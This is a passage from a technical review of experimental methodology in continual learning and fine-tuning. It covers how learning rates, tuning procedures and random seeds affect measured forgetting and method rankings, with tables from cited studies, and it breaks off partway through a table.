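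In the first row, a gap in forgetting of almost 32 points disappears. In the other three rows, reinforcement learning still learns more or forgets less, but by two to four points instead of more than twenty. These remaining gaps may underestimate the advantage of reinforcement learning, since Joshi and colleagues varied the settings of supervised fine-tuning but ran reinforcement learning with only one configuration for each comparison.

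The smaller batch helps explain why a lower rate was enough here. In the first row, the rate fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 128 to 16. Both runs made two passes over the data, so the second took eight times as many steps at a fifth of the rate, and the sum of the rates over all its steps was 1.6 times as large. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also reports that a fixed low rate severely limited learning. Its method takes smaller steps when the loss on the current batch is high and larger ones as the loss falls.

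Joshi and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model learns from its own answers with guidance from a copy that has seen the example answer. They tested seven learning rates and three batch sizes on Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing the settings for both learning and retention removed most of the difference between the methods on chemistry questions and on using software tools, but not on law questions. There, SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on earlier abilities, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

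Whether LoRA or full fine-tuning forgets less can depend on which learning rates and checkpoints are compared. A well-known result from 2024 is that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and forgets less. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reproduced this in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* when they gave each method the rate at which it learned the new task best. But when they compared checkpoints saved during training at all the rates, they found that for every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, a small language model, there was a fully fine-tuned one that forgot less and learned at least as much. Results on Llama-2-7B also favoured full fine-tuning.

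Choosing each method's best learning rate for the new task is not enough to compare forgetting, because the methods may end up at different points on the trade-off between learning the new task and retaining old ones. Comparing whole trade-off curves avoids this problem, but the methods should have similar numbers of checkpoints, because a method with more checkpoints has more chances of a lucky result.

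The same problem may affect *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trained BERT, an older language model, on a sequence of tasks. Forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but full fine-tuning had the higher final accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%). The inequality in the second section implies that LoRA's learning accuracy was at most about 60%. A lower learning rate might also have greatly reduced forgetting in full fine-tuning, and a sweep would show how much its learning accuracy would fall.

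### Epochs and optimisers

Extra epochs can make up for a lower learning rate only if there are enough of them. Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch at a low rate produced small gains on chemistry but didn't match the best two-epoch result at a higher rate. A third epoch adds 50% more steps, while the rates in their sweep differed by up to a factor of 20. Smaller batches were more useful, generally learning as much as larger batches or more without extra forgetting, provided the rate was below the level at which severe forgetting began.

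The same learning rate also has different effects in different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the rate, so larger gradients produce larger steps. AdamW divides each part of the gradient by an estimate of its usual size, so each parameter changes by roughly the rate itself. Using the same rate for both would therefore be meaningless when comparing them.

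Liu and colleagues searched over learning rates for each optimiser. For the same amount of learning, models forgot least when fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pre-training, whether that was AdamW or Muon, a newer optimiser designed for matrices. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot considerably more.

### Training only some layers

Freezing layers restricts the directions in which the parameters can move, so it can change how much a model forgets even at a fixed learning rate. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, tested whether it also changes how methods rank. They compared five methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier made of eight blocks of layers, and trained either all 8 blocks or only the last 1, 2, 3 or 6. They used five datasets in the task-incremental setting and, for each dataset, ran every method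 at every training depth on the same 11 task orders.

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of method pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The mean τ between rankings at different depths ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, to 0.79 on KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters. If there were no ties, changing the depth reversed an average of about 25% of the pairs on Fashion MNIST and 10% on KMNIST.

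Some of these reversals are probably noise. On Fashion MNIST, several methods were within a few points of each other while the standard deviation across task orders reached eight points, so even two repeats at the same depth might rank them differently. The final average accuracies on CIFAR-100, in percent, provide clearer evidence:

| Method | Last block | Last 2 | Last 3 | Last 6 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
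| "DER" | 63 | 71 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 62 | 70 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| GEM | 52 | 55 | 57 | 61 | 71 |
| Online EWC | 52 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 57 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 63 |

Synaptic Intelligence, like EWC, penalises changes to important parameters. GEM comes last when six blocks are trainable, but it beats both penalty methods by at least six points when all eight are trainable. No standard deviation in that comparison exceeds 1.8 points. The top two methods are almost tied at every depth. It is unclear which method "DER" refers to, because the paper cites Dynamically Expandable Representation but describes a constraint on the network's outputs, as in Dark Experience Replay.

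These experiments can't fully separate the effect of depth from the effect of the learning rate. Iordache and colleagues used the same starting rate, 10⁻³, for every method and depth, and they acknowledge that some changes in ranking may come from settings that suit one depth better than another. They also started from random weights, so the frozen layers never learned useful features. Freezing part of a pre-trained model could have a different effect.

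### Why one shared rate can be unfair

Using the same learning rate for every method can favor some methods over others, because they change the loss in different ways. In the one-parameter example, adding an EWC penalty of (λ/2)w² to the new loss raises its curvature from 1 to 1 + λ. Gradient descent diverges when the rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. With λ = 24, this limit is 0.08, so at a shared rate of 0.1 EWC would diverge while sequential fine-tuning would train normally. Both would train at a shared rate of 0.01, but after ten steps sequential fine-tuning would have forgotten so little that it would appear to need no protection against forgetting.

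A similar problem may explain a disagreement about LoRA. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning when both used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. In *Merge before Forget* (2025), the best of three rates for sequential LoRA training was 10⁻⁴, and performance collapsed at 10⁻³. The models and tasks differed, but 10⁻⁵ may have been too low for LoRA.

Selecting a learning rate for each method can also change the conclusion of a comparison unrelated to forgetting. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds each. With separate rates, LoRA's accuracy rose by 1.9 points and its standard deviation across seeds fell from 2.0 points to 0.7. Full fine-tuning had led by about two points in an inconclusive test, but in the new test the methods were equivalent to within one point.

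If a shared learning rate happens to suit one method, using it is like tuning that method and leaving the others at a poor setting. It is fairer to tune the rate separately for each method, with a similar amount of tuning for each and a selection rule fixed in advance.

### Best score and sensitivity

Plotting ACC, forgetting and learning accuracy against the learning rate, on a logarithmic axis, shows a method's best score after tuning and how much the score drops when the rate is poorly chosen. If ACC is low at low rates because learning accuracy is low, the model needs a higher rate or more steps. If ACC falls at high rates while learning accuracy stays high, the cause is forgetting.

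The curves hold only for the number of training steps used in the experiment. In the one-parameter example without a penalty, the learning rate that minimises the average of the old and new losses is 0.067 for ten steps and 0.007 for a hundred.

The range of learning rates that come within a stated margin of the best result summarises sensitivity, but it can mislead if it is based only on the new task. In the sweep by Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, the rates 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ all gave a new-task gain within three points of the best, but the drop on the worst-affected other task grew from 0.5 to 19.6 points over the same rates. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem when they raised the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 16 to 64. Tool-use accuracy rose by one point, which was one more correct answer out of 97, while scores on earlier abilities fell by nine points.

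The sweep also shows why sensitivity is worth reporting separately from the best results. SDFT's best results were close to those of supervised fine-tuning on two of the three tasks, but on all three it had a wider range of learning rates between mild and severe forgetting. This makes SDFT easier to tune, though it takes about 1.9 times as much compute to train and adds another hyperparameter.

The grid of rates limits how precisely a paper can give such a range. If a paper tests only three rates, each ten times the last, the edges of the range are very uncertain. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested 43 rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², which is more than most experimenters can run. A coarse grid with extra rates near the best one is usually a reasonable compromise. If the best rate is at the edge of the grid, experimenters should extend the grid.

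Each method also needs its own learning-rate curve. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested its baseline, SDFT, at five or six learning rates for each model and dataset, but compared them with a single run of its own method. This helps rule out a badly tuned baseline but doesn't show whether the new method is less sensitive to the learning rate.

The range of learning rates that appear safe also depends on the choice of tests. At the highest rate in the sweep by Joshi and colleagues, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a free-form response, such as writing code, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. A paper that used only fixed-option tests would report a much wider range of apparently safe rates.

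## How hyperparameters should be chosen before a comparison

If each method should have its own learning rate, the experimenter needs data for choosing it. The usual procedure is to train on the whole task sequence with every candidate setting, measure accuracy on validation examples from all the tasks, and keep the best setting. This is impossible with a real stream of data, because examples from later tasks aren't available when training starts and the stream can't be rerun with a better learning rate.

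*Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) pointed out that searching for hyperparameters over all the tasks breaks the rule of visiting each task only once and in order. Its experiments used such grid searches anyway, to give competing methods the best possible chance. The paper recommends that continual-learning methods at least avoid hyperparameters that strongly affect the results, but this is hard because even sequential fine-tuning depends so much on the learning rate.

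Cha and Cho (2025) also object, in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, that the reported score comes from the same sequence that determined the settings, so it overestimates how well the method would do on a new sequence. They list papers that tuned directly on the test data, including those that introduced BiC, Weight Aligning, Dynamically Expandable Representation and FOSTER.

### Five procedures and their costs

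Suppose there are K tasks and H candidate settings. In full-sequence tuning, the usual procedure described above, the experimenter finds the best setting and then retrains on all K tasks with it, usually on the training and validation data combined.

In first-task tuning, the experimenter tries every setting on the first task only and uses the one with the best validation accuracy for the rest of the sequence. This takes little compute and needs only data available at the start. But there is nothing to forget during the first task, so tuning on that task can't measure forgetting. EWC, for example, adds its penalty only after the first task, so every penalty strength gives the same result there. The learning rate that suits a new network may also be high enough to make it forget old tasks later.

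One compromise is to apply full-sequence tuning to only the first m tasks and then fix the settings. If m is at least two, tuning can take some forgetting into account. The final score should exclude the tuning tasks, because the settings were chosen to suit them.

An experimenter can also tune at each task by training a copy of the current model on the new task with each setting and keeping the best copy. Choosing the best copy using only the new task's validation data accounts for learning but not forgetting. Including the old tasks' validation sets corrects this but requires storing them. Examples from the replay buffer need no extra storage, but the model has already trained on them, so its accuracy on them overestimates its accuracy on unseen examples from the old tasks.

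Several papers try to reduce the computation needed for tuning at each task. *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios* (Semola, Hurtado and colleagues, 2024) uses an analysis of variance to find the hyperparameters that matter most. *Online Hyperparameter Optimization for Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) uses a bandit algorithm, which learns from earlier trials which settings to try next. Cha and Cho object that the bandit approach requires more computation during training and adds hyperparameters of its own.

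In the fifth procedure, the experimenter builds a practice sequence from a separate dataset, with the same number of tasks and classes per task as the real sequence. The experimenter tunes on the whole practice sequence, then applies the best settings to the real one unchanged. The tuning can be done before the real sequence begins, but the procedure works only if good settings carry over from one dataset to another.

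The table counts how many times each procedure trains on a task, including the final run. It assumes one run per setting:

| Procedure | Data used for tuning | Task trainings | With 10 tasks and 90 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | All tasks | HK + K | 910 |
| First task | Task 1 | H + K | 100 |
| First m tasks | Tasks 1 to m | mH + K | 280 (for m = 3) |
| Each task | Current task, sometimes with old data | HK + K | 910 |
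| Separate dataset | None from the real sequence | HK + K | 910 |

### Do good settings carry over to new data?

Cha and Cho tested this with more than 8,000 experiments in class-incremental learning. In the tuning phase, they drew 30 random hyperparameter settings for each method and trained with each on five random class orders. They kept the setting with the highest harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy. In the evaluation phase, they used that setting on a different dataset, again with five class orders.

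For one comparison, they took two sets of 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with no class in common. They divided each set into ten tasks. The table gives final accuracy and then average incremental accuracy, in percent. PODNet is a distillation method:

| Method | Published settings, first set | Selected settings, first set | Selected settings, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
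| Experience replay | 41.2 / 59.8 | 44.8 / 59.9 | 44.3 / 61.5 |
| iCaRL | 40.5 / 60.1 | 42.6 / 61.3 | 42.4 / 63.4 |
| BiC | 39.6 / 64.3 | 54.2 / 67.3 | 58.8 / 71.8 |
| Weight Aligning | 53.3 / 68.9 | 54.7 / 69.5 | 59.9 / 72.9 |
| PODNet | 46.7 / 64.1 | 55.4 / 68.7 | 57.5 / 71.8 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 62.0 / 72.1 | 63.3 / 72.9 | 70.2 / 77.1 |
| FOSTER | 60.7 / 70.0 | 58.4 / 72.0 | 61.5 / 68.4 |
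| MEMO | 59.6 / 70.0 | 57.9 / 71.3 | 61.9 / 71.4 |

The FOSTER and MEMO papers reported small leads over the older Dynamically Expandable Representation, but here it beats both methods in every column. Cha and Cho conclude that the newer methods had been overfitted to familiar sequences, and stress that on the second set both fell behind even BiC, Weight Aligning and PODNet. That is true of average incremental accuracy, though MEMO's deficit is within the noise. Both newer methods still beat all three on final accuracy.

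The published lead was also missing on the first set, before any settings had to carry over to new data. This may be partly because 30 random settings were too few for the newer methods. On the first set, the settings found by the search gave lower final accuracy than the published ones, by 2.3 points for FOSTER and 1.7 for MEMO. The published settings also had a higher harmonic mean, which was the search's own criterion, so the search found nothing as good for these two methods. It improved on the published settings for the other six methods in the table.

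BEEF, another recent method that enlarges the network, shows a clearer failure to carry over. With a first task of 50 classes followed by five tasks of ten, it beat Dynamically Expandable Representation by 2.5 points of final accuracy on the first set but trailed it by 0.7 on the second. In the ten-task version, BEEF produced no score because its training loss became undefined with some seeds.

Cha and Cho also tuned each method on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and, separately, on 50 ImageNet classes, then tested both sets of settings on new classes from each source. With six tasks, MEMO scored 64.6% on the new CIFAR classes with the CIFAR settings and 50.6% with the ImageNet ones, while BiC scored 58.2% and 39.7%. The CIFAR settings were also better on the new ImageNet classes, by up to 5.8 points, for all eight methods that produced scores. The CIFAR search therefore probably just found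 better settings, rather than benefiting from tuning on similar data. This suggests that the outcome of a 30-trial search depends a lot on luck.

The published ranking also failed to hold among methods that start from a pretrained image model. L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt, listed in order of publication, train small added inputs called prompts. Each method's paper reported gains of 7 to 10% over its predecessors on a collection of bird photographs. Cha and Cho tuned the methods on half of the bird species and tested them on the other half in 20 tasks. The final accuracies were 54.1% for L2P, 59.8% for DualPrompt and 58.2% for CODA-Prompt. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, the same settings gave 66.0%, 65.5% and 66.7%, respectively.

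### Is the first task enough?

Lee and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and varied the tuning procedure. They compared five replay methods, each with a buffer of 5,120 images: experience replay, iCaRL, DER++ (a variant of Dark Experience Replay), ER-ACE (a variant of experience replay) and ESMER (which adds distillation). The tuning grid had ten learning rates and three values for each additional coefficient, which gave 10 settings for experience replay, iCaRL and ER-ACE, 30 for ESMER and 90 for DER++.

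The table gives the final average accuracy with first-task tuning minus that with full-sequence tuning, in percentage points. The setting is class-incremental, and each accuracy is a mean over three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | +0.8 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| iCaRL | 0.0 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| ER-ACE | +0.9 | +0.8 | −2.0 |
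| ESMER | −2.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| DER++ | +0.8 | −0.8 | −3.9 |

First-task tuning was ahead in seven of the 15 comparisons and behind in eight. Lee and colleagues concluded that all the procedures perform similarly and recommended the one that needs the least compute. They had expected tuning at each task to help when tasks differ, so they also tried sequences of 20 tasks with between two and ten classes each. On those sequences, first-task tuning was on average 0.4 points behind full-sequence tuning, and no procedure was consistently best.

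The choice of settings mattered, since only a few of the 90 settings for DER++ came close to the best result, and the methods' default settings were usually worse than tuned ones. So the first task contains useful information about which settings will work.

But "similar" is too strong for some of the results. The 15 differences in the table average −0.65 points. (Lee and colleagues give −0.42, which doesn't match their individual results.) If the differences were independent, a 95% interval for the average would run from about −1.5 to +0.2. The average loss could therefore be more than a point. Most of the individual comparisons are even less certain, because three runs give such wide intervals. To show that two procedures are equivalent, an experimenter would have to state in advance how large a difference matters, and then run enough seeds for the whole interval to fall below it.

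Three runs can be enough to reveal a large difference. On Tiny ImageNet, DER++ scored 39.9% with full-sequence tuning and 36.0% with first-task tuning, and neither standard error exceeded 0.7. This drop moved DER++ from second to fourth among the five methods. DER++ may have dropped the most because it has two replay coefficients to tune, and tuning on the first task can't measure how well they protect old tasks.

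Over the same 15 comparisons, tuning at each task did worse on average than tuning on the full sequence. The gap was 0.7 points when tuning used only the new task's validation data. It was 1.3 points when old validation sets were included, perhaps partly because this version never trains on the validation data. With examples from the buffer, the gap was 2.7 points, and ESMER lost almost ten points on CIFAR-10.

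These results are compatible with Cha and Cho's because only Cha and Cho changed the dataset. Lee and colleagues found that settings chosen using only the start of a sequence, which takes less compute, are often about as good as those chosen using the whole sequence. But every later task came from the same dataset as the first, so the first task was representative of them. Cha and Cho chose settings using the whole sequence, then tested them on a different dataset. A setting chosen on the first task of CIFAR-100 could therefore work well for the rest of CIFAR-100 and badly on other images.

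First-task tuning is a reasonable default for replay methods with large buffers on a fairly uniform sequence of tasks. It is a poor choice for penalty methods such as EWC, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. Tuning those methods requires at least two tasks or a separate dataset. A paper that claims one method is better than another in general should also show that the advantage holds on a dataset that wasn't used for tuning.

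### Tuning on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of selecting hyperparameters on the test data. They tested eight models on each of five non-sequential benchmarks, two for images or signals and three for language. They did 30 runs per model on each benchmark. In each run, they drew a new data split and 30 random hyperparameter settings, and trained the model with every setting. They then selected one of the 30 trained models by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. In total, they trained 36,000 models.

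The inflation is the difference in test accuracy between the two selected models. It can't be negative, because the second model has the highest test accuracy of the 30. Fregonara and colleagues found significant inflation on all five benchmarks, but it was often small compared with other sources of noise, such as the split of the data. In many cases, both rules selected the same model. When they tuned every model on the test set, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Comparing a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data is still unfair, because only the first model's accuracy is inflated.

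This is some comfort to readers of older continual-learning papers, but it applies to those papers only partly, because Fregonara and colleagues gave each model 30 settings, whereas continual-learning methods often have grids of very different sizes. Suppose all the settings of two methods are equally good, and each measured accuracy has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the best of 10 results will overstate the true accuracy by about 0.8 points, and the best of 90 by about 1.2. With Lee and colleagues' grids, test-set tuning would then give DER++ an advantage of almost half a point over experience replay from noise alone. In practice this advantage would usually be smaller, since most settings are worse than the best one.

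The study also doesn't address the use of future tasks. Tuning over the full task sequence with separate validation examples avoids choosing hyperparameters that do well on the test set by luck, but it still uses data from tasks the model hasn't reached. This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary experiment, which has no later tasks.

### Lifetime tuning in reinforcement learning

The same problem arises when an agent learns by trial and error in a changing environment. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the standard practice lifetime tuning. For Atari games, designers test each setting for 200 million frames, select the best, and then report its results over the same number of frames. This isn't possible for an agent meant to learn indefinitely, because it has no earlier lifetime in which to test settings.

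*Position* reports experiments with two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC, in several continuing and changing environments. When hyperparameters were tuned over the agent's whole lifetime, all the algorithms did equally well, so the comparison couldn't show which ones were suited to continual learning. When tuning covered only a fraction of the lifetime, recently developed continual-learning algorithms beat the standard ones.

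Stricter tuning made the newer methods look better here but worse in Cha and Cho's experiments, so restricting the tuning data doesn't consistently favour simple or old methods. Full-length tuning can hide a real advantage, because an experimenter can find settings that happen to keep an unsuitable algorithm working for exactly the length of the test.

### Equal search budgets

A new method can win a comparison because its inventors tuned it more. The obvious remedy is to give every method, including the baselines, the same number of trials. *How Far Away Are Truly Hyperparameter-Free Learning Algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, 2025) examined optimisers that are supposed to need no learning rate, in ordinary, non-continual training. Calibrating them across a range of tasks improved them greatly, but they still lagged slightly behind a standard optimiser with similar calibration. They might have appeared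 better than the standard optimiser if it had not been calibrated too.

Giving methods the same number of trials doesn't mean they are tuned equally thoroughly. Cha and Cho gave experience replay and FOSTER 30 trials each, but their search space contains 5,000 settings for experience replay and 50 million for FOSTER. The size of the space matters less than the share of settings that work well. If 5% work well, 30 random draws have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of including at least one of them, however many hyperparameters there are. The chance falls to 26% if only 1% work well.

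An equal tuning budget penalises a method that is hard to tune. This is fair when measuring what a user would get for a given amount of effort, but it can underestimate what the method can achieve. Experimenters can show both by plotting the best validation result found so far against the number of trials. They should also include the published settings as one of the trials, which would have prevented the losses of FOSTER and MEMO on the first ImageNet set. When methods differ a lot in training time, hours of computation are a better unit than trials.

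Using the same penalty strength λ across methods can be as unfair as using the same learning rate. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) provides an example. EWC usually estimates a parameter's importance from the squared gradients of the loss on old examples. An example that the network already classifies confidently has a tiny gradient, so it adds almost nothing to the penalty, even though later training could still make the network forget it. Wiest's version divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output.

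With two classes and 99% confidence in the right answer, that squared size is 0.01² + 0.01², or 0.0002. Dividing by it makes the example's contribution 5,000 times as large. With the same λ, the two methods would apply penalties of very different strengths, so each needs its own search for λ.

### Reporting the search, and fixing the protocol

A paper should list every hyperparameter value it tried, the rule for choosing among them, and the settings chosen. Readers can then see whether a best value lies at the edge of the grid and whether one method had a larger search than another. The paper should also report failed runs, because if a method fails with one seed in five, the average over the other four describes only the runs that succeeded.

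Results for RanPAC, which compares images with class averages from a pretrained model, show how a summary can hide such failures. Cha and Cho tuned it on ImageNet-R and tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for image models, split into 20 tasks. RanPAC had the highest average incremental accuracy of six methods, at 67.7%, but the second-lowest final accuracy, at 38.5% with a standard deviation of 31 points over five class orders. Some runs had evidently collapsed late in the sequence. It is sensible to count a run that fails to finish as chance-level accuracy, both in tuning and in the final comparison.

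Before seeing any test results, experimenters should fix the methods, search spaces, number of trials, selection metric, treatment of failed runs and number of final seeds. They should then tune on validation data, record the winning settings, and run the test evaluation once. Experimenters who leave these choices open can easily extend the search when a new method loses, or stop as soon as it wins. If a bug forces a second test evaluation, the paper should report both results.

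Wiest follows the central part of this approach by including, alongside its results in five areas, a held-out evaluation with hyperparameters selected on validation data. There, the change in weighting alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Because validation data determined the settings of both methods, this gain is much more convincing than one of the same size picked from a grid of test results. It is still a result on one dataset, and testing the same settings on another would show whether they carry over.

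## Random seeds and what a few runs can show

Retraining a method with the same hyperparameters but a new seed usually gives a different score. To show that one method is better than another, an experimenter needs to find a larger gap between their scores than new seeds alone would likely produce.

### What a seed changes

A seed sets the starting weights, the batch order and sometimes the task order. It can also set which units dropout switches off and which examples enter the replay buffer. If the starting weights vary between runs but the stored examples stay the same, the spread in results leaves out the variation that comes from which examples are stored.

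Bouthillier and colleagues (2021, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*) found that data sampling, starting weights and hyperparameter choice all markedly affected results in non-continual machine learning. They recommended varying as many of these sources of variation as possible.

In continual learning, random differences between runs have time to build up. Two runs that finish the first task with slightly different weights start the second from different points. If a replay buffer happens to hold poor examples of a class, the model trains on them again during every later task. Differences can also build up through generated replay. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the previous model generates 300 imitation training examples before each new task. A model that has partly forgotten a task probably generates worse examples of it, trains on them and forgets more.

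If each task added an independent random deviation with standard deviation σ, and earlier deviations persisted unchanged, the spread after K tasks would be σ√K. After 100 tasks it would be ten times as large as after one. Real training can amplify or erase deviations, so the spread may grow faster or slower.

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but it does not make its score typical. Zhang and colleagues repeated an unusually good run three weeks later and got the same score, which does not show how well other seeds would perform.

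### What "±" can mean

If n runs have scores x₁ to xₙ with mean m, their standard deviation is

s = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)² / (n − 1) ), for i = 1 to n

It describes how much single runs differ from one another. The standard error, s/√n, describes how uncertain the mean is, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. A 95% confidence interval is m ± t·s/√n, where t depends on n. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true mean. With few runs they are very wide:

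| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.55 |

Papers often print "±" without saying which of these quantities follows it. *PatchAdaNet* (Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show how much this matters. Its method learns image features without labels, keeps some of them fixed and penalises changes to the rest. Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image model, on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks with 15 seeds. The mean accuracy was 22.3% and the standard deviation was 4.1 points.

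The same 15 results could appear as 22.3 ± 4.1 (standard deviation), 22.3 ± 2.3 (confidence interval) or 22.3 ± 1.1 (standard error). A reader who mistook the standard error for a standard deviation would expect nearly all runs to score between 20% and 24.5%, but the actual scores ranged from 17.9% to 28.5%.

The standard deviation can be computed with a divisor of n or n − 1, where n is the number of runs. NumPy uses n by default, which makes the result 18% smaller for three runs.

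### Three runs of a language model

Zhang and colleagues tested one combination of methods at two generation temperatures, which control how random the generated replay examples are. At the lower temperature, three seeds gave final accuracies of 30.3%, 16.2% and 17.1%, for a mean and standard deviation of 21.2 ± 7.9%. At the higher temperature, the result was 20.8 ± 2.1%.

The 95% interval is about 2% to 41% for the lower temperature and about 16% to 26% for the higher one. Zhang and colleagues rightly warn that the 30.3% run, reported alone, would have suggested a large improvement. They also correctly call the two means statistically indistinguishable, but the interval for the difference extends roughly 18 points in either direction, so these runs could have distinguished the means only if the gap had been very large.

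They conclude that temperature affects the spread of the scores but not their average. The evidence for this is also weak. The ratio of the two variances is (7.9/2.1)², or about 14. If the true spreads were equal, a ratio at least this extreme would occur about 13% of the time with three runs on each side, according to a two-sided F-test. Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of spread. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured one, or 4 to 50 points for the lower temperature and 1 to 13 for the higher.

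Zhang and colleagues also report that scores varied by 2 to 6 points between seeds for combinations with replay and much less for the others. In their full results, though, four combinations that used replay without merged LoRA had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.9 points on the collection of random strings. Some of the methods that varied least ended with scores so close to zero that they had little room to vary. The paper's explanation for the variation is plausible, since less random generation produces less varied replay examples and leaves more to luck, but testing it would take more seeds.

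### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To detect a difference d between two methods with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n ≈ 16 s²/d²

runs, where s is the standard deviation across runs. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. If the standard deviation and the difference are both 2 points, each method needs 16 runs. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take 64.

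The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers of runs. With three runs per method, an ordinary t-test has 80% power only if the true difference is about three standard deviations, or 6 points in this example. With five runs, the difference must be about two standard deviations.

Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. If the standard deviation is 2 points and each method has three runs, the measured difference must typically exceed 4.5 points to be significant. If the true difference is 2 points, a significant measured difference will usually be more than twice that.

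Early evidence that averages over a few runs can mislead came from reinforcement learning. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings. They split the runs at random into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. On a second robot, the difference was not significant.

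The low p-value was a false positive, because the runs differed only in their seeds. It probably came partly from testing whole learning curves, whose neighbouring points are far from independent. Testing one score per run avoids this problem. Islam and colleagues recommended averaging over more than five runs and reporting the number of runs.

### Pairing runs by seed

A paired comparison gives both methods the same starting weights, batch order and, where possible, stored examples. The experimenter then subtracts one score from the other within each pair. If a seed makes the problem harder for both methods, much of its effect cancels.

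If both methods have standard deviation s and their scores have correlation r across seeds, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − r). The number of pairs needed is then about 16(1 − r)s²/d². A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs, and a correlation of zero doesn't reduce it. Using the same seed number for both methods doesn't guarantee a useful pairing. If one method draws extra random numbers, the two runs may train on different batches from then on.

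Paired runs can share something other than a seed, such as the order of tasks. *TASSO* (Sun, Barbato and colleagues, 2026) compares the method it introduces, also called TASSO, with an earlier one, SnD, by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight datasets in turn. Both methods used the same eight task orders. TASSO's final accuracy was higher in every order, by between 0.55 and 1.26 points and by 0.97 on average. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.27 points. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give 0.37, so pairing removes almost half the variance.

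A sign-flip test measures how unlikely such a result would be if the methods were equally good, so that each difference was as likely to be positive as negative. The test goes through every combination of signs, 2⁸ or 256 here, and counts those whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Only the all-positive and all-negative combinations qualify, so the two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078. But the eight orders are rotations of a single sequence, so they are weaker evidence about other orders than eight independently drawn ones would be.

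With n pairs, the p-value can't be lower than 2/2ⁿ. That minimum is 0.25 with three seeds, 0.0625 with five and 0.0078 with eight. So even a method that wins on all five seeds can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test. A paired t-test can give a p-value below 0.05 with five seeds, but it assumes the differences are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with five numbers.

### Eight seeds and several tests

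Ma and colleagues used this test in their experiments with letter codes for sentiment. They trained two language models of about seven billion parameters each, using 16 methods and eight seeds per method, for a total of 256 runs. Within each seed, all methods used the same new examples in the same order.

In one group of tests, they compared replay with three alternatives. I-GEM applies GEM's constraints to the gradients of the LoRA matrices. PEGP removes gradient components that would disturb features used for old examples. ARR keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones and also trains on general web text. The table gives the differences from replay in accuracy on old questions, in percentage points, for the Mistral model. The uncorrected p-values follow from the corrected ones that Ma and colleagues report:

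| Method | Difference from replay | 95% interval | p, uncorrected | p, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GEM | −2.2 | −4.9 to 0.6 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| PEGP | −19.6 | −32.3 to −6.8 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
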